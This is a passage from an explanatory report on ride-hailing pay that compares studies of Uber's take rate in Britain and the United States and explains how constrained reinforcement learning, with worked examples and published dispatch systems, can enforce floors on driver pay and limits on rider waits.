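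The refusal rate is another weakness. The data contain one refusal rate per driver, covering her most recent three months of driving, so for many trips it reflects behavior long after Uber set the pay. Poor offers may also have caused some of the refusals. Kala tried to estimate what each driver's rate would have been without the switch, but the estimated effect was then about six times as large and too imprecise to be useful.

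A convincing test would need data on the offers drivers refused as well as those they accepted. Researchers could then check whether drivers at the same place and time received different offers depending on their past responses. Ideally, some drivers would refuse offers at random for a few weeks, so that their history didn't just reflect their circumstances. Uber already holds much of this data, and a lawsuit in Amsterdam, discussed later, concerns how it sets drivers' pay.

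### Would a ban leave drivers better off?

Kala opposes a blanket ban because it could give up gains. In places that switched, fares and waits fell, and more selective drivers joined. Kala would prefer taxing platforms' profits and sharing the money with drivers, or making it easier for competitors to enter.

In the opening example, replacing fully personalized pay with a single $13 offer lowers total surplus by $1.65 per request but raises drivers' surplus by $2.45. If the platform instead kept personalizing pay and paid drivers an extra amount between $2.45 and $4.10 per request, both it and the drivers would do better than under a ban on personalized pay. Without that extra payment, which personalized pay does not itself include, drivers are better off with the ban.

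The gain in total surplus also depends on drivers answering honestly. In the two-trip example, if patient drivers refuse strategically and the platform does not anticipate it, total surplus falls to $11.60, compared with $14.70 when the platform offers $13 both times. Some trips are lost only because drivers refuse them to protect their future pay. A believable promise from the platform not to use past refusals would remove that incentive.

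A ban as broad as the one Dubal sketches would also leave more riders without a car. If pay could depend only on distance, driving time, location and time of day, a platform could not pay more when a concert ends early or a train line fails, or raise its offer after several drivers had turned a trip down.

A narrower rule could forbid platforms from using a driver's own acceptances, refusals and earnings to set her pay. It would stop the individual learning that Kala suspects while still allowing higher pay during shortages. But the $10.55 offer in the queue example would remain legal. Drivers would also still find it hard to predict what they will earn in an hour, which is Dubal's central complaint.

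## What trip records show after Uber separated fares from driver pay

Uber used to charge a 25% commission in Britain, so a driver who received £15 for a trip knew that the rider had paid £20. If Uber raised the fare to £24, her pay rose to £18. Uber ended this arrangement in London in February 2023 and across the country by that summer. It now calculates the fare and the pay separately for each trip. Both depend on the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the chance that the rider or driver will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. The driver no longer sees the fare, and Uber forbids her to ask the rider about it.

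In the United States, the link between fares and driver pay seems to have weakened in stages. Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) describes the records of three long-serving drivers, whose pay moved in step with fares until Uber cut their pay in 2019. Pay and fares diverged much more after upfront fares arrived in 2022. Early that year, Uber told The Markup that it had seen no effect on earnings in cities where upfront fares had run for more than six months.

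Researchers need both the fare and the driver's pay for the same trip to calculate the take rate. Drivers' apps show only the pay, so researchers have had to find the fares elsewhere.

### Recovering the fares

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the largest British study, audited Uber's pay using records from 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, requested the records on the drivers' behalf under data protection law, which lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver, with no trip number to connect a fare to a payment. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, matched fares to payments by timestamp and checked with drivers that the fares were the ones riders had paid.

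In February 2022, Uber reorganized its payments after losing a Supreme Court case over drivers' employment status. The fare field in the trip records no longer matched what riders paid, and the commission entries disappeared. Usable fares returned only a year later, with the new pricing system. The audit therefore has no measured take rate for the 12 months before that system, and its 25% baseline comes from older records and the rate Uber advertised.

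### Lower hourly pay, mostly from longer waits

The drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts trips and the drive to each pickup. The employment tribunal in the Supreme Court case also counted time spent logged in and available for work. The table gives the audit's averages under both definitions, adjusted for inflation but before deducting fuel, insurance and other costs.

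| Hours counted | Year before the change | Year after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, pickups and waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | 14% |
| Trips and pickups only | £37.01 | £35.91 | 3% |

The share of time that drivers spent on trips and pickups, calculated by dividing each figure in the top row by the one below it, fell from about 60% to 53%. If that share had stayed at 60%, hourly pay including waiting would have fallen by about 66p instead of £3.14. Longer waits therefore caused nearly four-fifths of the loss, and lower pay for the work itself caused the rest. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

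Drivers who helped design the audit blamed a recruitment drive, which one of them put at 10,000 new drivers. Such a drive would produce the same pattern as the open entry described earlier, and could do so under any pay formula. Binns and colleagues say that changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers may also have affected pay. Uber introduced the system across the country within months, so the researchers had no unaffected British drivers for comparison.

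Averages for all drivers also mix people who joined at different times, so Binns and colleagues followed 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before and the year after the change. These drivers' average pay, including waiting time, fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. The researchers call this a larger fall than the one for all drivers, which makes sense only if they did not adjust these two figures for inflation. In that case, the drivers' real loss was more than £1.45 an hour.

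Of the 114 drivers, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, then their pay diverged, with the gap narrowing somewhat towards the end of 2024. Some of this divergence comes from the method, since sorting drivers by whether their pay later rose or fell will always produce a gap. Chance alone would be unlikely to leave more than four-fifths of drivers earning less, but a general fall in demand could have that effect.

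Binns and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in hours worked or years of experience, but the drivers who did better tended to accept more offers. Kala estimates that American drivers who accept more offers earn less per trip. Both findings can be true because these drivers also spend less time waiting.

### How Uber can earn more at the same average take rate

Uber's take rate now varies widely from trip to trip. Drivers often receive only 50% to 60% of the fare and sometimes less than half, while on other trips Uber pays them more than the fare. DM News' *Uber Finally Confirms How Much It Takes From UK Drivers* reports that Uber's updated terms allow a service fee of 3% to 49% per trip. In the audit, the median take rate after the change was 29%, up from the fixed 25%, but the mean was still 25%. Only 46% of the drivers still received an average of at least 75% of the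 fare.

Uber's surplus, meaning fares minus driver pay before Uber's other costs, rose much more than these percentages suggest. For each hour that drivers spent on trips and pickups, it averaged £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024, a rise of 38%.

The mean take rate can stay the same while Uber's income rises because the mean gives a £10 trip the same weight as a £40 one. Suppose a driver completes five trips, which take two and a half hours including pickups:

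| Fare | Uber's share at a fixed 25% | New take rate | Uber's new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £2.50 | −10% | −£1.00 |
| £10 | £2.50 | 25% | £2.50 |
| £20 | £5.00 | 30% | £6.00 |
| £20 | £5.00 | 35% | £7.00 |
| £40 | £10.00 | 45% | £18.00 |
| **£100** | **£25.00** | **Mean 25%, median 30%** | **£32.50** |

Riders pay the same £100 and the mean take rate is still 25%, but Uber's surplus rises from £10 to £13 an hour. The driver's pay for the five trips falls from £75 to £67.50.

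Write $k_i$ for the take rate on trip $i$ and $p_i$ for its fare. Uber's share of all the money is then

$K = \dfrac{\sum_i k_i p_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \bar{k} + \dfrac{\mathrm{Cov}(k,p)}{\bar{p}}$

where $\bar{k}$ and $\bar{p}$ are simple averages over trips. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(k,p)$, is positive when Uber takes a higher percentage of expensive trips. It adds 7.5 percentage points in the example, so $K$ is 32.5%.

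Binns and colleagues found in the drivers' records that as the fare per minute rose, Uber's percentage rose and the driver's pay per minute fell. They use this pattern to explain the 38% rise, but it probably accounts for only part of the rise. The earlier period includes 2020, when the records still show a 20% commission. Raising the commission from 20% to 25% increases Uber's income from the same fare by a quarter, and Uber made that change two years before it introduced dynamic pricing.

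Higher fares also raise Uber's surplus even if its take rate stays the same. Binns and colleagues describe an inflation adjustment for hourly pay but not for this surplus, and prices rose quickly between the two periods. In the year after the change, drivers received £35.91 for each hour of trips and pickups, and Uber's surplus of £11.70 was about a quarter of the two amounts combined. If the figures are comparable, Uber's share was still close to 25%, and most of the 38% rise in its surplus came from higher fares and the earlier rise in commission. This rough estimate may understate Uber's share, because the pay figure can include money from outside the fare, such as tips.

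### Whether pay became harder to predict

An experienced driver knows roughly what a trip of a given length will pay at a given time. Binns and colleagues tested whether such knowledge still held by training statistical models on one year's trips and using them to predict pay in another year from more than 60 details of each trip. They scored the models with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average.

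A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, far worse than guessing. A model trained on 2017 trips still scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, so the low score may be due more to oddities in the 2022 records, whose fields Uber had changed, than to the new pay system.

Models trained and tested within a single year scored 0.86 in both 2022 and 2023, so pay still followed a pattern. Binns and colleagues accept that drivers may be able to learn it over time, but one driver sees far fewer trips than the researchers had and has to start again whenever Uber changes the system.

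### Uber's response to the audit

Uber told TaxiPoint that it did not recognise the audit's figures (*Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop*, 2025). It said its British drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from the year before, and that they receive a weekly summary of how the money from their trips was split between them and Uber. The £1 billion total does not contradict the audit, which measured hourly earnings. Uber had earlier said its take rate had been stable for many years, and the audit's mean take rate supports this.

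The weekly summary also uses a different calculation. Uber excludes passenger discounts and payments to third parties, such as London's congestion charge, from its share, while Binns and colleagues measured pay against the full fare. In one British driver's summary, reported by the website GOOD, 67.9% went to the driver, 26.1% to Uber, 4.5% to third-party fees and 1.5% to promotions. Uber's share would be 32.1% if it included everything the driver did not receive.

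The audit's sample is a more serious limitation. Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and the 258 in the audit had volunteered through a campaigning organization, so they may have been unhappier with Uber than most. They were also somewhat younger than London's private-hire drivers overall. Worker Info Exchange went further than the audit by estimating that British drivers lost $1.6 billion in the year to March 2025. It based this on a rise in Uber's worldwide commission from 20% to 30%, although the mean commission in the audit's British data had stayed at 25%.

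### Higher estimates from the United States

Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, has published some of the highest estimates of Uber's take rate. Sherman's 2025 study, *How Uber Became a Cash-Generating Machine*, analyses 24,532 trips by a single driver. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (Ocampo, 2025), a fact sheet from the advocacy group National Employment Law Project, reports the study's main result, that the take rate rose from about 32% at the start of upfront pricing to 42% by the end of 2024.

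One driver's trips can show how that driver's own work changed, but not how the national average changed. The driver may have moved to longer trips or busier hours, which would change the take rate even if Uber priced each type of trip as before.

Sherman's follow-up, *Uber's Long and Winding Road to 50% Take Rates* (2026), covers about 50,000 trips that the three drivers mentioned earlier made over nine years in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. The drivers got their records from Uber, and an earnings app called GigU put them in touch with Sherman. According to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026), each had driven in the same city for at least five years, mainly on standard and mid-priced services. Uber took no more than 20% of their fares about ten years ago and more than 50% in 2026.

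The similar trend in three cities makes it less likely that one driver's habits explain the result. But Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, overstates the study's findings when it cites them as evidence that Uber's average take rate has passed 50% in many cities. Data from three drivers who use the same earnings app cannot establish an average for even one city.

A Colorado study found a lower take rate and a different trend. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, describe a web tool they built with a drivers' union. Drivers log in through a payroll-data service called Argyle, which retrieves what riders paid as well as what drivers earned. The researchers checked the data by booking rides with a colleague who drives for Uber. Their formula for the take rate, $k$, is

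$k = \dfrac{\text{platform fees}}{\text{rider's price} - \text{tips}}$

Forty-five drivers completed 76,625 rides between 2017 and 2024, with an average take rate of 30%. The most common rate was about 28.5% on airport trips and 27.2% on others. The weekly average peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024, a year when Sherman's driver was losing a growing share of each fare. Calacci and colleagues could not determine when Uber changed its pricing in Colorado. The mix of drivers in the data may also have changed, so the trend is less reliable than the overall average.

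The drivers thought Uber took 55% of their fares on average. It actually took 33%, and they considered 21% fair. Trips on which Uber keeps most of the money are probably easier to remember than ordinary ones.

### Why the figures differ

FairFare's averages give at least three different take rates. The average ride cost $24.71, including a $2.82 tip. The driver received $13.60 in base pay, and Uber's fees were $7.44.

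- The published average is 30%, which appears to be a mean of the percentages for each trip.
- Dividing the average fee by the average price without the tip gives 34%, because this counts expensive trips for more. On surge trips the gap is wider, at 31% and 38%.
- Counting everything apart from base pay and tips as Uber's share gives 38%, although some of that money may have gone on taxes, tolls or driver bonuses.

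Calacci and colleagues also left out trips on which Uber lost money. In the five-trip example, dropping the first trip would raise the mean take rate from 25% to about 34%. Keeping such trips, as the Oxford audit did, would have lowered FairFare's average.

Insurance makes an even larger difference. In January 2026, before Sherman's follow-up appeared, Uber said it had kept an average of 21% of each fare in the third quarter of 2025. It told San Francisco Public Press that Sherman's earlier estimates were "wildly and historically misleading". On its weekly earnings page, Uber defines the amount it keeps as what riders pay minus what drivers earn, excluding tips, tolls and certain fees, taxes and surcharges. It lists commercial insurance, which American states require it to carry, on a separate line.

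*20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone* (Ismail, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Gridwise that insurance takes up about 21% of an average Uber or Lyft fare. Adding that to Uber's 21% gives 42%, which matches Sherman's figure for the end of 2024. The two estimates cover different periods and the exact match is probably a coincidence, but insurance could explain most of the gap between Uber's figure and Sherman's. Ocampo gives a more extreme example, a weekly statement in which Uber's stated share was 17% and the driver's was 45%. Uber attributed the other 38% to taxes and operating expenses, so its take rate was 17% or 55%, depending on whether those are counted.

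Uber has a reasonable case for leaving out insurance, since money it pays to an insurer is not available to the company or the driver. Ocampo replies that drivers also pay for fuel, repairs and depreciation, and Uber does not subtract these before stating the driver's share. It is also unclear how much of the insurance line goes to insurance. Jalopnik reports that the line also covers "operational expenses", varies between nearly identical trips, and pays into an insurance company that Uber owns. Uber says the amount does not correspond to the insurance cost of each trip.

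The way Uber's share is defined can also change its trend. California recently reduced the insurance that platforms must carry, and Ismail reports that insurance costs in the western United States fell by 20.6% in the year to early 2026. Over the same period, rider prices rose by 3.4% and platform fees by 29.1%. If Uber keeps the money it saves on insurance, its share rises by its own measure, while the gap between fare and driver pay stays the same.

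Two other sources have more data than Sherman or FairFare. In *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a drivers' union analysed tax records for more than 1.4 million Seattle trips and found that Uber's average take per trip rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024, when it was about 35% of the fare. Gridwise's *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026) found that American riders paid nearly 10% more in 2025, while platform fees per trip rose by more than 33% and drivers' gross pay per trip by 3.6%. By the second quarter of 2026, drivers' gross pay had reached a record $15.78 per trip, according to Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026). Drivers' pay per trip can therefore rise even while the platform takes a larger share of the fare, provided fares rise fast enough.

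| Source | Records | Take rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues | 258 British drivers, after the 2023 change | Mean 25%, median 29% | Full fare minus driver pay |
| Calacci and colleagues | 45 Colorado drivers, 2017–2024 | Mean 30% | Platform fees, leaving out loss-making trips |
| Sherman's 2025 study | One American driver, to the end of 2024 | About 32%, rising to 42% | Fare minus driver pay |
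| Sherman's 2026 study | Three American drivers over nine years | At most 20%, rising to above 50% | Fare minus driver pay |
| *Taking Seattle for a Ride* | More than 1.4 million Seattle trips, 2019–2024 | 35% in 2024 | Amount Uber takes from the fare |
| Uber, quoted by Business Insider | Company average, third quarter of 2025 | 21% | Amount Uber keeps, with insurance counted separately |

The gap between fare and pay better measures how pricing divides the gain from a trip, because it covers all the money the driver does not receive. Uber's measure is closer to what the company has left for its other costs and profit.

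### What the records reveal about the method

None of these studies shows that RL set the fares or the pay. The closest thing to a description of the method is a remark that Binns and colleagues quote from Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. He told investors on a call in February 2024 that Uber was working on matching trips to drivers according to their preferences and behavior, with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This suggests that drivers' past choices affect which trips they see, and possibly their pay, but either a conventional prediction model or an RL policy could do that.

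The higher take rate on expensive trips is just as ambiguous, because a fixed rule could produce it as easily as a policy trained on profit.

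## Training under constraints that protect drivers and riders

A platform that trains a policy to maximize profit can also require it to stay within limits, such as a minimum for drivers' average pay or a maximum for the share of riders who wait too long. The usual model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds one or more costs to an ordinary MDP and sets a limit on each. A cost can be nonmonetary, such as a late pickup or an hour in which a driver earns too little.

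### Turning a limit into a price

Let $r_t$ be the reward and $c_t$ the cost at step $t$. Under a policy $\pi$, their expected totals are

$J(\pi) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad J_C(\pi) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]$

With a limit $d$ on the total cost, the problem is

$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$

An ordinary RL algorithm maximizes a single number, so it has no place for the limit. The standard solution is to charge the policy for breaking it, using a formula called the Lagrangian:

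$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,[\,J_C(\pi) - d\,], \qquad \lambda \ge 0$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the charge for each unit of cost above the limit. Imagine an opponent who chooses $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push $L$ down forever by raising $\lambda$. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than set $\lambda$ to zero, which leaves $J(\pi)$. Finding the best policy against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem:

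$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda)$

Training works in the opposite order, choosing the best policy for a given $\lambda$ and then adjusting $\lambda$. This is easier because, with $\lambda$ fixed, choosing the policy is ordinary RL with a reward of $r_t - \lambda c_t$. Reversing the order can change the answer to some optimization problems, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that it doesn't for CMDPs if the policy can be any rule, including a randomized one. For neural networks the result holds only approximately. The proof also assumes that at least one policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit.

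The method, known as primal-dual training, repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy for a while, using $r_t - \lambda c_t$ as the reward.
2. Run the policy and measure its total cost, $J_C(\pi)$.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, but never below zero: $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,[\,J_C(\pi) - d\,])$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the change.

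### A pay floor with two policies

Suppose a platform can use two policies in one district. Policy A earns the platform £100 an hour and drivers an average of £16. Policy B earns the platform £90 and drivers £22. The platform promises that drivers will average at least £20.

If the platform uses B for a share $q$ of the time, average pay is $16 + 6q$, which reaches £20 when $q$ is two-thirds. The platform then earns $100 - 10q$, or £93.33. Using B all the time would also keep the promise but earn only £90. The best policy for a CMDP may therefore have to choose between actions at random, as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) points out.

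Primal-dual training can find this mixture. Each policy's score is its revenue plus $\lambda$ times the amount by which pay exceeds £20, so A scores $100 - 4\lambda$ and B scores $90 + 2\lambda$. In the table, $\lambda$ starts at zero and $\eta$ is 0.1.

| Round | $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B | Policy used | Drivers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 90 | A | £16 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 98.4 | 90.8 | A | £16 |
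| 3 | 0.8 | 96.8 | 91.6 | A | £16 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 95.2 | 92.4 | A | £16 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 93.6 | 93.2 | A | £16 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 | B | £22 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 92.8 | 93.6 | B | £22 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 93.6 | 93.2 | A | £16 |

From round 6 the pattern B, B, A repeats, so B runs two-thirds of the time. The multiplier fluctuates around 1.67, where A and B have equal scores. This is also the revenue the platform gives up for each extra pound of pay, since switching from A to B lowers revenue by £10 and raises pay by £6. Raising the floor from £20 to £21 would reduce revenue by another £1.67.

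The platform could not get the same result by fixing $\lambda$ at 1.67 and training once, because the two policies would tie and the algorithm might choose A every time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deals with this by making the multiplier part of the state, so the live policy can keep switching as $\lambda$ changes.

A £20 minimum on average earnings protects drivers as a group, but it doesn't guarantee that any one driver earns £20. Drivers still earn £16 a third of the time, and the average would also be £20 if a third of drivers always earned £16 and the rest always earned £22.

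### HCRide: a limit on sending drivers where they don't want to go

*HCRide* (Jiang, Yang and Wang, 2025) applies constrained training to dispatch, with an objective that covers riders and a constraint that covers drivers. Neither includes fares, pay or platform revenue.

The reward for an order $i$ is

$r_i = -(1-\alpha)\,W_i - \alpha\,\dfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(W_k - W^*)^2$

Here $W_i$ is the rider's wait, and the sum runs over the $K$ riders in the same part of the city in the same hour. The reward is higher when their waits are close to a benchmark, $W^*$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this goal relative to short waits. The benchmark is longer where there are many riders for each driver who likes working there. A long wait therefore counts as fair in an area that drivers avoid, even though the people who live there are still poorly served.

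HCRide infers each driver's preferences from where she has driven before. It treats the areas she often visits, and those close to them, as preferred and the rest as unwanted. If an order would take her to an unwanted area, HCRide measures the distance from the destination to the nearest area she prefers. The constraint limits the total of these distances over all drivers.

For each order, nearby drivers are the candidates. A neural network scores every candidate and converts the scores into probabilities, so a better match is more likely but not certain. Two other networks predict future reward and future cost. The program uses both predictions to update the dispatch policy, then updates $\lambda$, and alternates until they settle. (One line of the published formula for $\lambda$ has the wrong sign and would make unwanted trips cheaper when there are too many of them. The line above it is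 correct.)

Jiang and colleagues tested HCRide on records of 1.07 million orders served by 1,200 vehicles in Shenzhen in 2021 and 214,000 orders served by 800 vehicles in New York in early 2024. They compared it with a short-sighted rule that minimizes total waiting one minute at a time, four unconstrained RL methods, and two established constrained methods, CPO and Lag-TRPO. They also tested HCRide with two other definitions of fairness. The table shows the reductions relative to the short-sighted rule.

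| Method | Average wait | Unevenness of waits between areas | Unevenness of waits within areas | Share of orders ending in unwanted areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCRide, Shenzhen | 5.48% | 13.39% | 16.67% | 19.52% |
| Lag-TRPO, Shenzhen | 3.78% | 8.55% | 9.77% | 12.74% |
| CPO, Shenzhen | 4.51% | 7.73% | 8.52% | 7.75% |
| AC-bgm (no constraint), Shenzhen | 4.03% | 6.92% | 7.73% | −2.25% |
| HCRide, New York | 7.15% | 15.11% | 19.98% | 24.41% |

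In Shenzhen, the short-sighted rule sent drivers to unwanted areas on 18.21% of orders, and Jiang and colleagues set a limit of 15%. HCRide's reduction brings the rate to about 14.7%. By the same calculation, Lag-TRPO finished at 15.9% and CPO at 16.8%, both above the limit. The reported spread of HCRide's results is equivalent to about 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than its margin below the limit, so some of its runs may have exceeded the limit too.

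The paper's headline result in Shenzhen is that waits were 1.77% shorter than with the best existing method, but that figure compares HCRide with Lag-TRPO. CPO had shorter waits than Lag-TRPO there, and HCRide's waits were only about 1% shorter than CPO's. The results show that one system can improve both measures, but they don't show how much longer riders wait because of the protection for drivers, since HCRide was not tested without its constraint.

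### Limits on lateness, coverage and subsidies

Tang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *RAST-MoE-RL*, limit how often riders get poor service. Their policy decides for each area whether to match waiting riders now or hold them in case a better match appears. No more than 5% of requests should be matched or picked up late, and a multiplier adjusts the penalty for exceeding that share.

They compared this with fixed penalties in a simulation based on Uber and Lyft trips in San Francisco in 2019. When a minute's wait for a match counted eight times as much as a minute's wait for the car, the policy matched everyone immediately and pickups averaged 29 minutes. With the weights reversed, riders waited 37 minutes for a match. The adaptive version averaged three minutes for the match and just under nine for the pickup, about a minute and a half less in total than the best fixed weights. The multiplier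 may not account for all of the improvement, because the adaptive version also changed the weight on pickups as traffic changed.

San Francisco had about 170,000 completed trips a day, so a 5% tolerance would allow thousands of late trips each day. They could all be in the same few neighbourhoods without breaking the limit.

In *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*, Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2025) simulated 18,000 vehicles in Shenzhen and required the free ones to stay spread out across the city at every 20-minute step. They measured spread by entropy, which is highest when vehicles are evenly distributed. Requiring at least half of the maximum entropy lowered the share of vehicles with a rider by less than 5% in the best case, though stricter requirements lowered it much more.

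Instead of a multiplier that rises after a breach, Jusup and colleagues used a log barrier, a term that falls towards minus infinity as the policy approaches the limit. In the two-policy example, with a barrier of weight 1, the platform would maximize

$100 - 10q + \log(16 + 6q - 20)$

The best $q$ is then about 0.77. Average pay is £20.60 and the platform earns £92.33, so the barrier costs the platform £1 and keeps average pay 60p above the floor. Training also has to start with a policy that meets the floor, because the logarithm is undefined below it.

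Riders in quiet areas benefit from this limit, but drivers have to go there without a passenger. The simulated drivers always comply. Jusup and colleagues recognize that repositioning costs drivers money and try to share the burden evenly, but they set no limit on the loss.

DiDi has tested a limit of a different kind on real orders. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D3-Subsidy*, describe a system that decides how much extra to offer drivers for accepting an order. The constraint caps the day's total subsidy at a fixed share of revenue, so it protects DiDi's budget from drivers, not drivers from DiDi. The subsidy for an order worth $r$ is

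$b = \dfrac{r}{2}\left(C + \dfrac{1}{\lambda}\right)$

up to a maximum for each order, where $C$ is the cap including a small tolerance. If $C$ is 5% and $\lambda$ is 10, a £20 order carries a subsidy of £1.50. If the budget is running out and $\lambda$ rises to 20, the subsidy falls to £1. The formula does not use a driver's identity or history, so it avoids the individual targeting that Kala suspects at Uber.

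The researchers rejected ordinary trial and error because overspending during an experiment could not be undone. Instead, they trained the system on records from 133 Brazilian cities. It generates plausible versions of the rest of the day and uses them to choose $\lambda$. This makes it related to offline RL, which learns entirely from past data.

In a seven-day test in one city in February 2026, the system never broke the cap. Completed rides were 1.59% higher and drivers' revenue 2.31% higher than under DiDi's existing method. However, the test split individual orders between the two methods instead of using a switchback, so some of the extra rides may have been taken from the half handled by the existing method.

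### Breaches during training

In the two-policy example, drivers earned £16 in each of the first five rounds, and later rounds never made up the shortfall. Over the first 20 rounds, drivers averaged £19. Starting $\lambda$ at 2 instead of zero would have prevented the shortfall, because the B, B, A pattern would have begun in the first round.

A real policy is slower to respond because it changes gradually. While pay is below the floor, $\lambda$ keeps rising, and by the time pay has caught up $\lambda$ is too high. The policy then gives up more revenue than it needs to until $\lambda$ falls, and pay can drop below the floor again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that the ordinary multiplier adds up past breaches and takes no separate account of where the cost is now or how fast it is changing. They include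 all three:

$\lambda_k = \max\left(0,\ K_P\,e_k + K_I\sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\right)$

Here $e_k$ is the amount by which round $k$ exceeds the limit, and the three $K$s are weights. The first term responds immediately to a breach and disappears when the breach ends. The last term responds to a rapid rise in the cost, before the total has built up. In tests on simulated robots, this damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

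Choosing the weights becomes harder when there are several limits, as there would be for a platform that made promises to drivers, riders and restaurants. *LOCU* (2026) tested this kind of controller on a task with more than one constraint and found that only a narrow range of settings kept costs reasonably steady near their limits. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates and corrects for outside disturbances. It reduced the swings further, but only in simulations.

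Mathematical guarantees for constrained training can also hide breaches. Most allow what Müller, Alatur and colleagues call error cancellation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), where doing better than the limit in one round offsets a breach in another. By that standard, one round at £16 and two at £22 count as no violation. Müller and colleagues designed an algorithm with a proven guarantee that doesn't allow such offsets. The sum of its breaches grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average breach per round shrinks towards zero.

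Even this guarantee applies only to a policy's expected result. A policy that picks A or B at random each morning gives drivers expected pay of £20 every day, but they still earn £16 on a third of days.

A platform can avoid testing early versions of a policy on real drivers by training on past data or in a simulator, but it then relies on the data or simulator to represent the market well, including the entry of new drivers when earnings rise.

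### Limits that no policy can meet

If the floor in the example were £25, neither policy could reach it, and the multiplier would rise by 0.3 every round under policy B indefinitely. With only two policies this would do no further harm, but a real dispatcher has many more to choose from. As $\lambda$ grew, the dispatcher would give up more and more revenue for tiny increases in pay, and any other limits with smaller multipliers would have little effect on its choices.

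A very large multiplier on a constraint is a useful warning that it may be impossible to meet. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a study of self-driving cars, treats any multiplier above a set threshold as infinite and concludes that the car cannot meet the safety limit from its current position. A ride-hailing platform could apply the same test to a floor on driver pay. It could also train a policy on driver pay alone to find the highest pay that policy can achieve, then set the floor below that.

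When drivers can join freely, a dispatch policy may not be able to sustain a high floor on drivers' hourly earnings. The platform would need to let the policy change something besides dispatch, such as pay per trip or the number of drivers online.

### Protecting each driver

The platform could protect drivers individually by giving each one her own floor and multiplier, $\lambda_i$. When a driver fell behind, her multiplier would rise and her pay would count for more in dispatch. In the earlier theatre example, driver A scored £4.75 and driver B £22.50, so B got the trip. A's expected pay from it was £14.25. If A had earned little that evening and her multiplier was 1.5, her score would rise by £21.38 to £26.13, and she would get the trip instead (assuming B's multiplier was zero and counting only this trip).

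The software would have to track what each driver had earned so far, which Lyft's and DiDi's published driver states leave out. It would also have to coordinate the multipliers, since two drivers who have both fallen behind cannot take the same trip. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that agents that each handle a constraint alone may violate it as a group. Their method coordinates the agents' choices and performed well with up to ten agents in a navigation task. However, its guarantees assume that one agent's actions do not affect where another ends up, which is not true in dispatch because a driver who takes an order removes it from everyone else's options.

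The guarantee can cover work instead of pay. *A Stochastic Growth Model for Online Platforms* (2026) describes a matching model by Iyengar and Singal in which each worker's expected number of future jobs must never fall below a set minimum. An unlucky worker may still get fewer jobs than expected.

A platform can limit bad days directly by counting them. Suppose each day scores 1 if a driver averages less than £18 an hour and 0 otherwise, and the average score may not exceed 0.05. If each day uses either policy A or policy B, A can then run on no more than 5% of days. The platform earns £90.50, which is £2.83 less than with the floor on average pay, but days at £16 an hour fall from a third of the total to 5%. If the platform applied the limit to each driver separately, it could not give all the bad days to the same people.

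A stricter guarantee would have to hold even if the platform's model of the market were wrong, for instance if demand were 20% lower than forecast. The multiplier method can fail in this case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which choosing the multiplier first and choosing the policy first lead to different answers, a gap that disappears when the model is certain.

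### What the limit measures and who sets it

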